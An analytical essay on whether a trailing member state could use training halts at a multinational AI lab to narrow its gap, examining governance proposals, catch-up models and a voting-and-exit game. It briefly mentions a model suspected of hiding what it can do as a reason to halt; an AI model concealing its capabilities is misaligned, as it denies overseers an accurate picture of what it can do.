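# Whether a trailing state could use halts of a joint AI lab to catch up

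## What a joint AI lab is and how a halt could favour one member

A joint AI lab is an organisation that several states own and govern together and that trains the most advanced AI models for all of them. Researchers have discussed the idea since at least 2019, often under the name "CERN for AI", after the European particle-physics laboratory. Supporters expect that a lab without close competitors could slow down when its models become dangerous, and that no single government would control those models.

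The members could slow down by calling a halt, which would stop the lab's frontier training for a fixed or open-ended period. Frontier training is training meant to produce models more capable than any that exist. Members might call a halt because tests show that a half-trained model could help an amateur build a biological weapon, or because its developers suspect that it is hiding what it can do.

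A halt may set some members back less than others. Suppose one member also has a national programme, meaning AI development by its own government or companies outside the joint lab, and this programme is a year behind the joint lab's work. If the programme continues during the halt, the gap narrows. That member could support a halt to gain a relative advantage rather than because of the stated risk. Fear of such bad-faith halts could make members distrust halts that others want for good reasons.

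No joint lab of this kind exists. The nearest thing is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December 2026 to make Europe less reliant on American and Chinese providers. It pools public computing capacity and private investment (Élysée press release, *L'Europe lance EFAI*, 2026). Private partners have reportedly committed €800 million over five years to the non-profit laboratory (Libnanews, *Intelligence artificielle*, 2026), and work should start in the second quarter of 2027 (Telecompaper, *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*). But EFAI's members are all behind, so a halt there would not hold back anyone ahead of them. A wider group, made up of the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission, called in September 2026 for mandatory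 testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

### Intelsat for AGI

Rules on who could stop a joint lab are found only in proposals. The philosopher William MacAskill sets out an unusually concrete one in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought. He models the project on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. He presents the plan as work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

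The plan has nine founding members. Five are the "Five Eyes" countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share intelligence. The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) matter to the supply of advanced chips. Other states can buy in later as non-founding members. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. MacAskill wants the resulting lead partly so that the project can stop and start. He thinks even pauses of a few months could be very valuable.

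In return, members give up their own frontier training. The main text of Forethought's proposal bans it, but the draft treaty in the appendix is less strict. A member may train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP (floating-point operations, the usual measure of training computation) if the project approves and can verify that the model will not gain the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. Members need no permission below that threshold, so national programmes would survive, but without their largest runs.

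Member countries vote in proportion to their equity. The US holds 52%, and the eight other founders share 15%, averaging just under 2% each. The plan reserves 10% for countries in good standing, roughly those that keep to the training limit and do not attack members. Non-founding members, including companies, can buy the remaining 23% in stages, but companies get no votes. Most decisions need a simple majority, while major ones need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

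### Who could stop it

The US can win an ordinary decision alone, since everyone else together has at most 48%. To pass a major decision, it needs another 14.7 percentage points and the support of five more founders. The other founders' combined 15% would be enough, with a third of a point to spare. No major decision can pass without the US. Any four founders can also block one, however small their stakes, because that would leave only five of the six needed.

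The US could also hold a larger share of the vote than its 52% stake suggests. If companies bought the whole 23%, the US would hold 52 of the 77 points that carry votes, or 67.5%. This is just over two-thirds, but it assumes that the count excludes non-voting equity, which the plan does not specify. Only the test of six founders would then restrain the US on major decisions, and the draft treaty in the appendix omits this test and requires only two-thirds of the vote share.

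Neither of the plan's two lists of major decisions includes a halt. The main text lists alignment targets (the values and aims that developers train into a model), deployment (putting a model to use) and the release of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with a copy can run and modify). The appendix adds, among other things, the choice of company, the exclusion of would-be members, treaty amendments and the enforcement of the project's agreements. Both lists are open-ended, so negotiators could add halts. As the text stands, stopping a training run is an ordinary decision, which the US makes. The same seems to hold for approving a large run outside the project. On that reading, the US could halt the joint lab while licensing a run of its own, and Japan or the UK could do neither.

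The other members have one chance to secure halts. The draft treaty has AI development follow a "responsible scaling policy", a set of rules that fixes in advance which safeguards a developer needs before it builds more capable models. Adopting the policy takes a supermajority of votes, so the US would need partners, who could use their votes to get automatic halts written into it. A member could later argue that calling such a halt is "enforcement", and therefore a major decision, but the halt would then need two-thirds of the votes.

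Outside the voting rules, the other founders have two physical levers. The first is a set of kill switches in the project's data centres, which the leaders of all founding members can access. MacAskill includes them in case the US tries to seize the data centres once AGI exists, and he puts half of the computing capacity in other founders' territory. He doesn't specify whether one founder's switch is enough to stop training. If it is, every founder, even one as small as New Zealand, has a veto that it lacks under the voting rules. If the switches work only in combination, a halt needs as many founders as the designers choose. MacAskill doubts that the US would accept this arrangement and suggests a milder one, in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy its own. A single founder could then reduce the lab's computing capacity but could not stop the lab.

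The second lever is the weights. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt them and give each founder a part, so that decryption takes two-thirds of the founders. One candidate method, Shamir's secret sharing, hides a key as one value of a polynomial and gives each party a different point on the curve. With a polynomial of degree five, any six points reveal the key, while five leave every possible key equally likely. Four of the nine founders could therefore withhold a finished model from everyone, including the US. This lever is less effective at stopping training than at stopping use. The chips must work on readable weights during a run, so a refusal takes effect when the project wants to reopen a stored model to deploy it or train it further.

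A trailing founder's power to halt this lab rests almost wholly on the kill switches and the split weights, which MacAskill describes in his main text but leaves out of the draft treaty. That fits the wider project, whose core idea, according to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), is to give other countries real influence over a small number of decisions and let the US run the rest.

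### Two other designs

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) divides control differently, proposing a lab that would be the only institution in the world permitted to build advanced AI. Signatory states would forbid all other training above a set amount of computation, require cloud providers to prevent such training, and check on one another's enforcement. MAGIC would begin with models no more capable than existing ones and expand slowly. If it could not prove a model safe, it would stop building and wait for new evidence. Halts would therefore be part of the lab's normal operation, but the proposal contains no voting rules and leaves open who would judge whether a model has been proven safe.

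*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes the opposite arrangement, a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership in which the US government would make decisions after notifying or consulting its allies. Belfield considers consensus, one vote per state, and votes weighted by funding, but expects the US to reject all three for fear of gridlock or of being outvoted. An ally that wanted a halt could complain or withdraw, and withdrawal would put some pressure on the US if that ally made the chips or the machines that produce them. Private developers would keep operating through the first three of the plan's five phases. Only in the fourth would the partnership absorb them, by getting priority access to the most advanced chips. A halt before then would stop the shared project but let American companies keep working, so the US, as the leading member,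 would be the most likely to gain.

These designs allow very different amounts of computation outside the lab. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10^24 FLOP for MAGIC, a thousandth of the limit in the Intelsat plan. By Belfield's estimate, OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twenty times what MAGIC would allow, whereas a member of Intelsat for AGI could train a model with fifty times as much computation as GPT-4 without asking anyone. A fixed limit also loosens over time because better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation, so a national programme could keep improving during a long halt without exceeding the limit. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower theirs as algorithms improve.

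### Why halting might need fewer votes than deploying

Some designers want a halt to be the easiest decision a lab can take, because a needless halt wastes time but a catastrophe may be irreversible. If *D* is the loss from delay, *L* is the loss from a catastrophe, and *p* is the chance that continuing leads to one, halting is better whenever *pL* > *D*, or *p* > *D/L*. If the catastrophe would be a thousand times worse than the delay, a risk of just over 0.1% is enough to justify a halt. People will disagree about risks that small, and a lab that needs two-thirds of its members to agree to a halt would keep training when a smaller majority took the danger seriously.

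Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, developed the practical side of this case for a purely American government project. Any member of technical staff should be able to stop a training run at once, because the engineers who work with a model will usually see a danger first. Toyota gives its production-line workers the same power over quality faults. Under this proposal, longer pauses need approval from more senior people. Continuing is harder than stopping, because the technical team must argue, with evidence, that the next step is safe, and a supermajority of the project's board must accept the argument. This happens before training begins, after its first main stage, before internal use and before each grant of wider access. A minority of the board can therefore hold up the project if it is unconvinced.

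*Towards Equitable Agile Research and Development of AI and Robotics* (2024), a set of governance rules for research projects, also includes formal thresholds of this kind. More than a third of the votes can pause work, or one person can where safety is critical. Stopping work takes more than half of the votes, and winding it down takes more than two-thirds.

The same rule invites suspicion among states. The inequality above assumes that delay is a loss, but for a member whose own programme gains ground during a halt, *D* may be negative, and that member then benefits from halting at any level of risk, including none. The other members see only the vote, so they cannot tell a government that fears the model from one that wants six months to catch up, and a government may well have both motives.

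Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges in a footnote that staff might sabotage the project under cover of safety concerns, but argues that requiring senior approval for any pause of more than an hour should limit the damage. That works when everyone answers to the same government. A joint lab has no such superior, so longer halts would need approval from the members, who are themselves suspected of misusing them.

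Powerful states would anticipate this. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines a related question, how states should vote on rules built into AI chips. If a major state cannot block new rules alone, others could combine against it, for instance to force a leading developer to share its technology. The paper therefore predicts that major states would bargain for a veto. It also presents a case against vetoes, since a supermajority that can restrain any one state is a check on concentrated power, and states might agree to it if they are unsure who will need restraining.

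Intelsat for AGI requires a simple majority of votes for a halt, but two-thirds of the votes and six founders for deployment. The US holds a majority of the votes, so only it benefits from the lower threshold. The other eight founders cannot vote through a halt without the US, though any four of them can block deployment.

### Allies, rivals and what counts as catching up

The leading member is the one with the most advanced national capability, and any member behind it is a trailing member. Trailing members want very different things. Britain or Japan may want enough capability to avoid depending completely on the US, and MacAskill lists the threat of a rival allied programme, an "Airbus for AGI", among the ways to get the US to share any control. An ally also has a reason to keep halts short, because any halt that brings it closer to the US also brings competitors outside the lab closer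 to both.

China is the obvious trailing rival, and its role depends on the lab's design. Belfield excludes it as an espionage risk. MacAskill would encourage it to join, but only as a non-founder, because he presumes that the US would refuse anything more. It could buy some votes but would have no access to a kill switch and no part of the weights. Under either plan, China could gain from a halt but could not cause one. The US and China might champion MAGIC together, and a Chinese vote for a halt could have real influence there. The worry about bad-faith halts is therefore most serious under MAGIC, although it also leaves a national programme the least legal room to advance during a halt.

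Catching up here means gaining national capability that does not depend on the joint lab. Using the lab's best model through an online service does not count, since the lab can cut off access. Catching up narrows the gap, which is how far a national programme is behind the joint lab's best model, measured in months of normal frontier progress. A programme that starts twelve months behind and makes three months' worth of progress during a halt is nine months behind when training resumes.

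Whether a trailing member can gain much from a halt depends on four factors. The first is whether national programmes continue, which depends on the rules, on how much compute (the chips and data centres for training and running models) a member controls, and on verification, the means by which members check that others are keeping to the halt. The second is spillover, the progress a follower makes by learning from, copying or using the frontier developer's work. A follower might steal the frontier model's weights, or use distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one to acquire part of its ability. The third is the length of the halt, because a few weeks may be too short for a national programme to finish anything. The fourth is how the leading member responds. It can wait, race ahead at home within the rules, or choose exit, which means resuming frontier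 training nationally, either by leaving the joint lab or by ignoring the halt.

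## How fast a trailing programme closes the gap during a halt

During a halt, a trailing programme can continue its own research and keep learning from the joint lab's earlier work. It will eventually run out of things to learn, because the lab is producing nothing new, but its own research can continue throughout the halt. How much of the gap it closes therefore depends on its mix of copying and original research as well as on the length of the halt. A programme that mostly copies will come close to the lab's level and then stall, while one that relies mostly on its own research can reach that level and pass it.

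A small model with illustrative numbers shows how fast the gap could close. It uses an idea from economics. To explain why education makes economies grow, Nelson and Phelps (1966) argued in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* that educated farmers and managers adopt new techniques sooner, and that the techniques in use improve faster the further they are behind the best ones known. Practice therefore ends up a constant distance behind knowledge if knowledge advances at a steady rate, but that distance shrinks towards zero if knowledge stops advancing.

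In that account, followers only adopt what others have discovered. In *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, Benhabib and Spiegel (2002) applied the account to countries trailing a technological leader and let the followers innovate too. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) uses nearly the same equation to ask how long a country that pauses its AI development stays ahead of one that doesn't.

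### The model

Count capability in months of normal frontier progress. While the joint lab is training, it advances by one month per month. The trailing programme gains *r* months per month from its own research. It also gains *kG* from spillover, where *G* is the gap and *k* is the share of the gap that it closes each month by learning from the lab. The gap therefore changes, per month, by

1 − *r* − *kG*

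When the gap is small, there is little left to copy and the lab pulls away. When the gap is large, copying is easy and the follower gains. The two balance at

*G* = (1 − *r*)/*k*

which is the usual gap, the one that persists as long as nothing else changes. (This needs *r* to be below 1. A programme whose own research matched the lab's pace would never fall further behind, and a faster one would catch up without any halt.)

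A halt removes the 1. The gap now shrinks by *r* + *kG* per month, quickly at first and then more slowly as the spillover dries up. If the gap is *G*₀ when the halt begins, then after *T* months it is

*G*(*T*) = (*G*₀ + *r*/*k*) e^(−*kT*) − *r*/*k*

until it reaches zero. Setting the right-hand side to zero gives the time to parity, when the trailing programme has drawn level with the halted lab:

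*T* = (1/*k*) ln(1 + *kG*₀/*r*)

Gan derives the same expression for a halted country.

A programme that manages half the lab's pace on its own (*r* = 0.5) and closes a twelfth of the gap each month through spillover (*k* = 1/12) has a usual gap of 0.5 × 12 = 6 months. A three-month halt cuts this to 12 × e^(−0.25) − 6, or about 3.3 months, and the programme reaches parity after 12 × ln 2, or about 8.3 months of halt. A pure copier that does no research of its own (*r* = 0) and closes a sixth of the gap each month also has a usual gap of 6 months, which a three-month halt cuts to about 3.6. After a full year of halt the copier is still 0.8 months behind, and its gap keeps shrinking for as long as the halt lasts but never reaches zero.

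The table holds the starting gap at six months and varies how much of the follower's progress is its own.

| Own research (*r*) | Spillover rate (*k*, per month) | Gap after a 3-month halt | Time to parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.0 months | 6.0 months |
| 0.75 | 0.042 | 3.2 months | 6.9 months |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 3.3 months | 8.3 months |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 3.5 months | 11.1 months |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 3.6 months | 15.4 months |
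| 0 | 0.167 | 3.6 months | never |

The values in the third column are nearly the same. A follower that has stayed a steady distance behind must have been making a month of progress each month, whatever the source of that progress, so it closes the gap at that speed on the first day of a halt. Whether it copies the leader or makes its own advances hardly matters in a halt of a few months, but decides whether it ends up ahead in a halt of a year.

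A halt also slows the trailing programme. In the example with *r* = 0.5, its pace falls from 1 month of progress per month at the start to 0.78 after three months, and to 0.5 once it has caught up. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) makes the same point about the US slowing its own companies. Chinese companies would then have less capable American models to distil from or steal.

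The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, judges that the follower is four to eight months behind and would need about twelve months to catch a halted leader. Gan uses these two judgments to estimate which row of the table is closest to reality, and finds that only a follower that depends heavily on spillover fits both. If the leader is six months ahead, spillover has to supply about 80% of the follower's progress, which corresponds to an *r* of about 0.2. The share is 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead. These shares depend on the twelve-month figure, which is a guess, since nobody has measured how long such a catch-up would take.

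The follower's mix of its own research and spillover also determines which cut would delay it more. With *r* = 0.5 and a starting gap of six months, cutting the follower's own research by a tenth delays parity by about 0.6 months, while cutting spillover by a tenth delays it by 0.2 months. For the heavier copier in Gan's example, the two cuts cause about the same delay.

### What happens when training resumes

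Once the lab restarts, the gap gradually returns to its usual size because the forces that held it there are still at work. The follower's gain from the halt decays at the rate *k*. With *k* = 1/12, half of the gain is gone after 8.3 months, and a year after a three-month halt the gap has grown from 3.3 months to 5. The pure copier loses its gain twice as fast, and a year after the same halt it is 5.7 months behind.

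Overtaking the lab doesn't make the gain permanent either. Suppose the halt lasts a year and *r* is 0.5. The trailing programme draws level after 8.3 months. It then has nothing left to copy, and gets 1.8 months ahead in the remaining 3.7 months. The lab restarts at twice the programme's speed and retakes the lead 3.7 months later, or sooner if it learns from the programme. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an analysis of how AI companies with less compute might compete, notes that spillovers run in both directions.

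Gan finds a starker version of this in one scenario, where the leader pauses for 36 months while the follower carries on and overtakes it. The leader is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which Gan treats as the end of the race. It does so only 3.6 months after restarting, because its stock of compute kept growing during the pause and the follower's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's pace.

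The gain lasts only if the trailing member comes out of the halt with a permanently higher *r*, perhaps because it used the time to build data centres or to hire researchers whom the lab no longer kept busy. The programme in the example would need a large increase in *r*, from 0.5 to about 0.72, to stay 3.3 months behind. Raising *r* to 0.6 would eventually leave the gap at 4.8 months, just over a month less than the usual six.

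Alternatively, the trailing state could use the narrow gap, or its brief lead, to do something that can't be undone once the lab resumes work. It might bargain for a larger share of control over the lab while its own programme looks like a credible substitute, or use a new cyber capability before its rivals can defend against it. Gan's analysis of agreements relies on a similar assumption, that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. If only finishing first matters, the follower in Gan's main scenario gains nothing decisive by overtaking.

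All this assumes that the lab restarts at its old speed from where it stopped, but it may make up some or all of the lost time. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two extremes. After a pause, progress could resume at the old rate, so that the lost time is never recovered, or the lab could jump to where it would have been without the pause. AI Impacts expects something in between. If the lab in the example recovers all three lost months, the gap is 6.3 months instead of 3.3. That is slightly wider than if there had been no halt, because the follower has spent three months learning from a lab that was making no progress. If the lab recovers half of the lost time, the gap is 4.8 months.

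Other technologies give little reason to expect that the joint lab would fully recover the progress it lost during a halt. According to the LessWrong post *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, catch-up growth after a pause is uncommon. Land speed records showed some, but it did not last. AI may be different, because factories would keep making chips during a halt and the lab could restart with more of them. A trailing member that wanted a halt for relative advantage would have to bet that the lab would not recover this way.

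### One long halt or several short ones

Members who want to stall the lab might find three short halts easier to justify than one long one, but the two options close the gap by different amounts. The table compares ways of spreading nine months of halt over three years, assuming *r* = 0.5, *k* = 1/12 and a lab that always restarts at its old speed.

| Pattern | Smallest gap reached | Gap at the end of year three |
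|---|---|---|
| No halt | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| One nine-month halt at the start | None (follower 0.3 months ahead) | 5.3 months |
| A three-month halt at the start of each year | 2.0 months | 4.1 months |
| A one-month halt every four months | 2.8 months | 3.5 months |

Only the long halt lets the trailing programme overtake the lab. Between short halts the lab rebuilds part of its lead, so in each new halt the trailing programme has to close some of the same gap again. Three years on, however, the trailing programme is closer to the lab after the short halts than after the long one, simply because the short halts are more recent.

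In this model the total benefit is nearly the same in each case. Each month of halt brings the follower one month closer for a year, or an equivalent such as two months closer for half a year, as long as it doesn't overtake. A state that needs parity at only one moment should prefer one long halt, which concentrates the benefit, to many short ones, which spread it out. The pattern matters much less to a state that just wants to depend less on the lab from year to year.

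If the short halts went on indefinitely, the lab would in effect be training at three-quarters speed. The average gap would settle at (0.75 − 0.5) × 12 = 3 months, half its usual size. Gan proves more generally that a follower never overtakes a leader that slows down without stopping, as long as the leader moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In the example, the joint lab would have to be idle for more than half of the time before the trailing programme pulled ahead for good. Well before that point, though, the slower pace would let the trailing programme catch up sooner during any further halt. It would reach parity in 4.9 months from a three-month gap, compared with 8.3 months from a six-month gap.

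Very short halts are probably worth less to the follower than the table implies. In the model behind the table, copied ideas raise capability immediately, but a real programme has to work out which ideas are useful and then train a system that uses them. Epoch AI puts a training run at, say, three months even for a company that knows exactly what to copy. A one-month halt would end before such a run finished, so by the time the follower had its new system, the lab would have resumed work and advanced further.

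### Which national programmes continue

We have assumed so far that only the trailing member has a working programme. The leading member may also have one, in which case the trailing member could narrow its gap with the joint lab without narrowing its gap with the leading member.

Suppose the leading member's national programme is usually two months behind the joint lab. That fits an *r* of 5/6 and the same spillover rate as before, 1/12. The trailing programme still has an *r* of 0.5 and is six months behind the lab, so it starts four months behind the leading member's programme. A three-month halt then has four possible results.

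| Programmes that continue | Trailing programme and joint lab | Leading programme and joint lab | Trailing programme's distance behind the leading one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6.0 months behind | 2.0 months behind | 4.0 months |
| Trailing only | 3.3 months behind | 2.0 months behind | 1.3 months |
| Leading only | 6.0 months behind | 0.7 months ahead | 6.7 months |
| Both | 3.3 months behind | 0.7 months ahead | 4.0 months |

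If neither programme continues during a halt, the gap stays the same. MAGIC comes closest to this, since its members would ban all large training runs outside the lab. But what each side could achieve by breaking the rules can still change. In Gan's main example, both countries pause while their stocks of compute keep growing, so a follower that secretly resumed work would progress faster the later it started. It would need 12 months to catch the leader if it cheated on the first day, 8.6 months if it waited a year and 5.7 months if it waited two.

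If only the trailing programme continues during a bad-faith halt, it closes two-thirds of the gap with its rival in three months, as critics fear. This could happen if the leading member had given up its own frontier work when it joined the lab, or if it kept to a ban that the trailing member secretly broke.

When only the leading programme continues, it is the trailing member that has reason to be suspicious. Intelsat for AGI, as drafted, and the early phases of Belfield's plan both seem to allow this arrangement. In the example, the leading member ends up ahead of the joint lab, and its lead over the trailing member grows from 4 months to 6.7 months.

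In the last row, both programmes gain on the stationary lab, but the distance between them stays at four months. The trailing programme does less research of its own but has more to learn, and these effects cancel just as they did before the halt. A trailing member that votes for a halt under these conditions therefore gets closer to the joint lab, but not to the rival it probably cares about most.

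This result depends on how easily the trailing programme can learn from the leading one after the leader passes the lab, a little over two months into the halt. From then on, the most advanced work is national, and the leading member may guard it more closely than an organisation with many owners could. After a year of halt, a trailing programme that learned as easily from its rival as from the lab would still be four months behind the leader. If it could learn only from the lab, it would be 6.3 months behind. In either case, the two national programmes would have passed the joint lab, and the halt would not have stopped the frontier from advancing.

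### Where the model breaks down

Nelson and Phelps called their own models "excessively simple", and applying the idea to AI simplifies further, partly because an AI programme's capability varies by task. Epoch AI looked at smaller models that developers had distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed by a factor of several on a test of graduate-level science questions, and by a factor of a hundred or more on a mathematics test. A trailing programme might therefore reach parity in mathematics during a halt but remain far behind in other tasks, such as running long software projects. Whether it had caught up would depend on what its government wanted the models for.

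The assumption that spillover grows in proportion to the gap is also doubtful for programmes that are far behind. Benhabib and Spiegel compared it with an alternative in which a follower learns most when it is moderately far behind, because very advanced techniques are hard to use without the skills and equipment that go with them. The alternative fit data on 84 countries from 1960 to 1995 better. It implied that 27 countries had too little schooling in 1960 to keep pace with American productivity growth, and 22 of them did fall further behind. National productivity over decades is only weak evidence about AI programmes over months, but it suggests that a member two years behind the joint lab would gain less from a short halt than the formula predicts, because it might lack the chips or engineers to use what it learned.

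The values of *r* and *k* could also change during a halt. A trailing government that saw a halt as a chance to catch up could move chips and people into its programme. If *r* doubled from 0.5 to 1 for as long as the halt lasted, the programme would reach parity after 4.9 months instead of 8.3. Spillover could fall at the same time if the lab tightened its security or restricted access to its models. The model assumes values for how much compute a trailing member could move and what could leak to it, but these are empirical questions.

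The most serious problem with the simple model is that it holds *r* constant, when AI increasingly does AI research and *r* therefore depends on the models a state already has. Gan accounts for this by making research ten times as productive at the end of the period studied as at the beginning, for the same compute, so a trailing programme's research speeds up as its models improve. In Gan's main example, the follower still slows down overall as it approaches the halted leader, because it loses more from fading spillover than it gains from faster research.

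The same feedback can also favour whoever is ahead. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), from RAND, models two competing blocs. If diffusion dominates, the technology gap between them closes by itself, halving in about five years at one of the rates considered. If the leader's better systems speed up its own research enough, the gap widens by itself, and at the highest rate simulated it would double in less than 17 months. Epoch AI similarly expects frontier companies to pull away from others in the next few years by using more and better AI researchers, even if the difference in compute stays the same.

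A halt to frontier training might not stop this process, because members could still run existing models. If the leading member's researchers can use the joint lab's best model while the trailing member's have only their own weaker one, the leading national programme has the higher *r* throughout the halt, and the gap may grow even though both programmes continue. If every member can use the lab's best model for research at home, the trailing member probably gets the larger boost, since that model is a bigger improvement on what it had.

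## When a trailing member would vote for a halt and when the leader would leave

A halt would also hurt the trailing member, which owns part of the joint lab and would lose its share of whatever the lab would have produced. The halt might also drive out the leading member, whose money, chips and engineers the lab probably depends on. This can be modeled as a game with two moves, in which the trailing member votes for or against a halt and the leading member then complies or leaves.

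Suppose the trailing member's vote is decisive, as it might be under MAGIC. Under Intelsat for AGI, the US can block any ordinary decision, so this situation would not arise. If the leading member also froze its own frontier programme when it joined, each month the trailing member's programme gains on the lab shortens the leading member's lead by a month.

### What each member weighs

If a halt lasts *h* months and narrows the gap by *N* months, the trailing member benefits when

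*aN* + *B* > *ch*

Here *a* is the value the trailing member puts on each month of catching up, *B* is the value of the risk that the halt avoids, and *c* is the value of the member's share of one month of the lab's output. In a needless halt, *B* is zero. A programme at its usual distance from the lab at first closes the gap by one month for each month of the halt, so a needless halt benefits the member only if *a* is greater than *c*. A state with no serious programme of its own has nothing to gain from a needless halt, because its *N* is close to zero.

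The leading member complies as long as

*AN* + *Ch* − *B* < *X*

where *A* is the value it puts on a month of lead, *C* is the value of its share of a month's output, and *X* is the cost of exit. On leaving, it would lose its partners' money and perhaps their chips, or the machines that make them. It would have to explain to its allies and its own public why it walked out of a safety halt. It would also face a renewed race, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a state that races makes its opponents more likely to race too.

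### The longest halt the leader would accept

Take the trailing programme from the earlier example, which starts six months behind the lab and would draw level after 8.3 months of halt. Count value in units of the trailing member's share of one month's output, so that *c* = 1, and let it value a month of catching up at twice that (*a* = 2). The leading member has a larger share and more to lose: *C* = 5, *A* = 5 and *X* = 30, so exit costs it as much as six months of its share of the output. All of these values are invented. With no real danger (*B* = 0), halts of different lengths have these effects:

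| Length of halt | Gap narrows by | Trailing member's net gain | Leading member's cost of complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.0 months | 0.9 | 9.8 |
| 2 months | 1.8 months | 1.7 | 19.2 |
| 3 months | 2.7 months | 2.3 | 28.3 |
| 4 months | 3.4 months | 2.8 | 37.0 |
| 6 months | 4.7 months | 3.4 | 53.6 |
| 8.3 months | 6.0 months | 3.7 | 71.6 |

The trailing member votes first, but it has to anticipate the leader's response. If the leader couldn't leave, the trailing member would want the halt to last until it caught up. But the leader's loss from complying passes 30 after 3.2 months, and it would leave if a needless halt lasted longer, so the trailing member should ask for no more than that. The threat of exit shortens the halt by more than half but reduces the trailing member's gain by only a third, from 3.7 units to 2.4, because the gap closes fastest in the first months of a halt.

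The limit depends heavily on *X*, the amount the leader loses by leaving. It falls to 2.1 months if *X* is 20 and rises to 6.8 months if *X* is 60. If *X* is above about 72, the trailing member can catch up without the leader leaving. So anything that makes leaving worse for the leader also lets the other members impose a longer needless halt on it.

In practice the trailing member would have to guess *X*, and a wrong guess could lose it the lab. Suppose it would be 15 units worse off without the lab, and it thinks *X* is either 20 or 30. Asking for a halt of 3.2 months instead of 2.1 would gain it 0.7 units if *X* is 30, but would lose it the lab if *X* is 20. The longer request is worthwhile only if the member thinks there is less than about a 4% chance that *X* is 20. Uncertainty about the leader's patience should therefore keep bad-faith halts short.

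The longest halt the leader would accept also changes if its national programme keeps running. The leader then loses output during a halt but keeps its lead over its rival, so it would accept up to six months. The trailing member would have less reason to ask for a halt, since it would not help it catch up.

### Halts that members can extend

A trailing member could get around the 3.2-month limit by requesting repeated three-month halts. The leader loses 28.3 units in the first halt, 25.3 in the second, because the gap closes more slowly, and 23.1 in the third. If the leader judges each request separately, it stays every time, since each loss is less than 30 units. After nine months it has lost 77 units and its rival has overtaken it.

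A leader that expects the trailing member to extend a halt would leave at the first request, although it would have accepted a single three-month halt. The trailing member might therefore gain from being unable to extend halts, because without a credible promise to stop at three months, it may not get a halt at all.

### Telling sincere votes from bad-faith votes

So far the leader has known that there was no danger. Suppose instead that there may be a danger that would take six months to fix, and the members vote on whether to halt for six months. If the danger is real, the halt is worth 40 units to each member, so the leader's net cost of complying is 13.6 units and it stays. If the danger is not real, the cost is 53.6 units and it leaves. Staying and leaving are equally good for the leader when it thinks there is a 59% chance that the danger is real.

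A trailing member's vote for a halt is weaker evidence of danger if the member might be acting in bad faith. Suppose that one such alarm in five is real, that a sincere member votes for a halt only when the alarm is real, and that a bad-faith member always votes for one. If the leader thinks there is a 10% chance that the trailing member is acting in bad faith, a vote for a halt raises its estimate of the danger from 20% to 71%, and it stays. If it puts the chance of bad faith at 50%, its estimate rises only to 33%, and it leaves even when the danger is real. The leader switches from staying to leaving when it puts the chance of bad faith at 17%, so fairly mild suspicion is enough to wreck a justified halt.

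The trailing member can anticipate this too. If losing the lab would set it back 15 units and the danger is worth 40, it will call a justified halt only when it puts the chance of exit below 74%. Above that, it does better to keep quiet about a danger it believes in. If the danger is worth only 10 units, the limit falls to 47%. As its fear of exit grew, the member would therefore stop warning about moderate dangers before severe ones.

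The same fear deters bad-faith requests much more strongly. A needless six-month halt gains the trailing member only 3.4 units, so it is not worth requesting once the chance that the leader leaves exceeds 19%. A moderate threat of exit could not keep filtering out needless requests while leaving the justified ones. If it did, the leader could trust every request and would stop leaving, and the trailing member would again gain from requesting needless halts.

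The only stable outcome is one in which bad-faith trailing members sometimes request needless halts and the leader sometimes leaves. If half of trailing members would act in bad faith, those members request a needless halt about 35% of the time, which makes staying and leaving equally good for the leader. The leader leaves after 19% of requests, so a bad-faith member neither gains nor loses on average by making a needless one. Nearly one in five justified halts therefore ends with the leader leaving, although both governments would have preferred to complete the halt.

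The leader most needs to know whether the danger is real, and its partner's motive for wanting a halt is only a clue to that. If the lab's own tests had already shown a 60% chance that the danger was real, the leader would stay even if it were certain that its partner wanted the halt for other reasons. A leader that already wants to leave can also use suspicion of bad faith as an excuse, by calling a justified halt a ploy.

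### Does a narrower gap make a renewed race more dangerous?

Most published models cover the race that would follow an exit, not the vote inside the lab. In an early one, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team picks a safety level between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's chosen safety level and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *E* to a loser, where *E* is the enmity between them.

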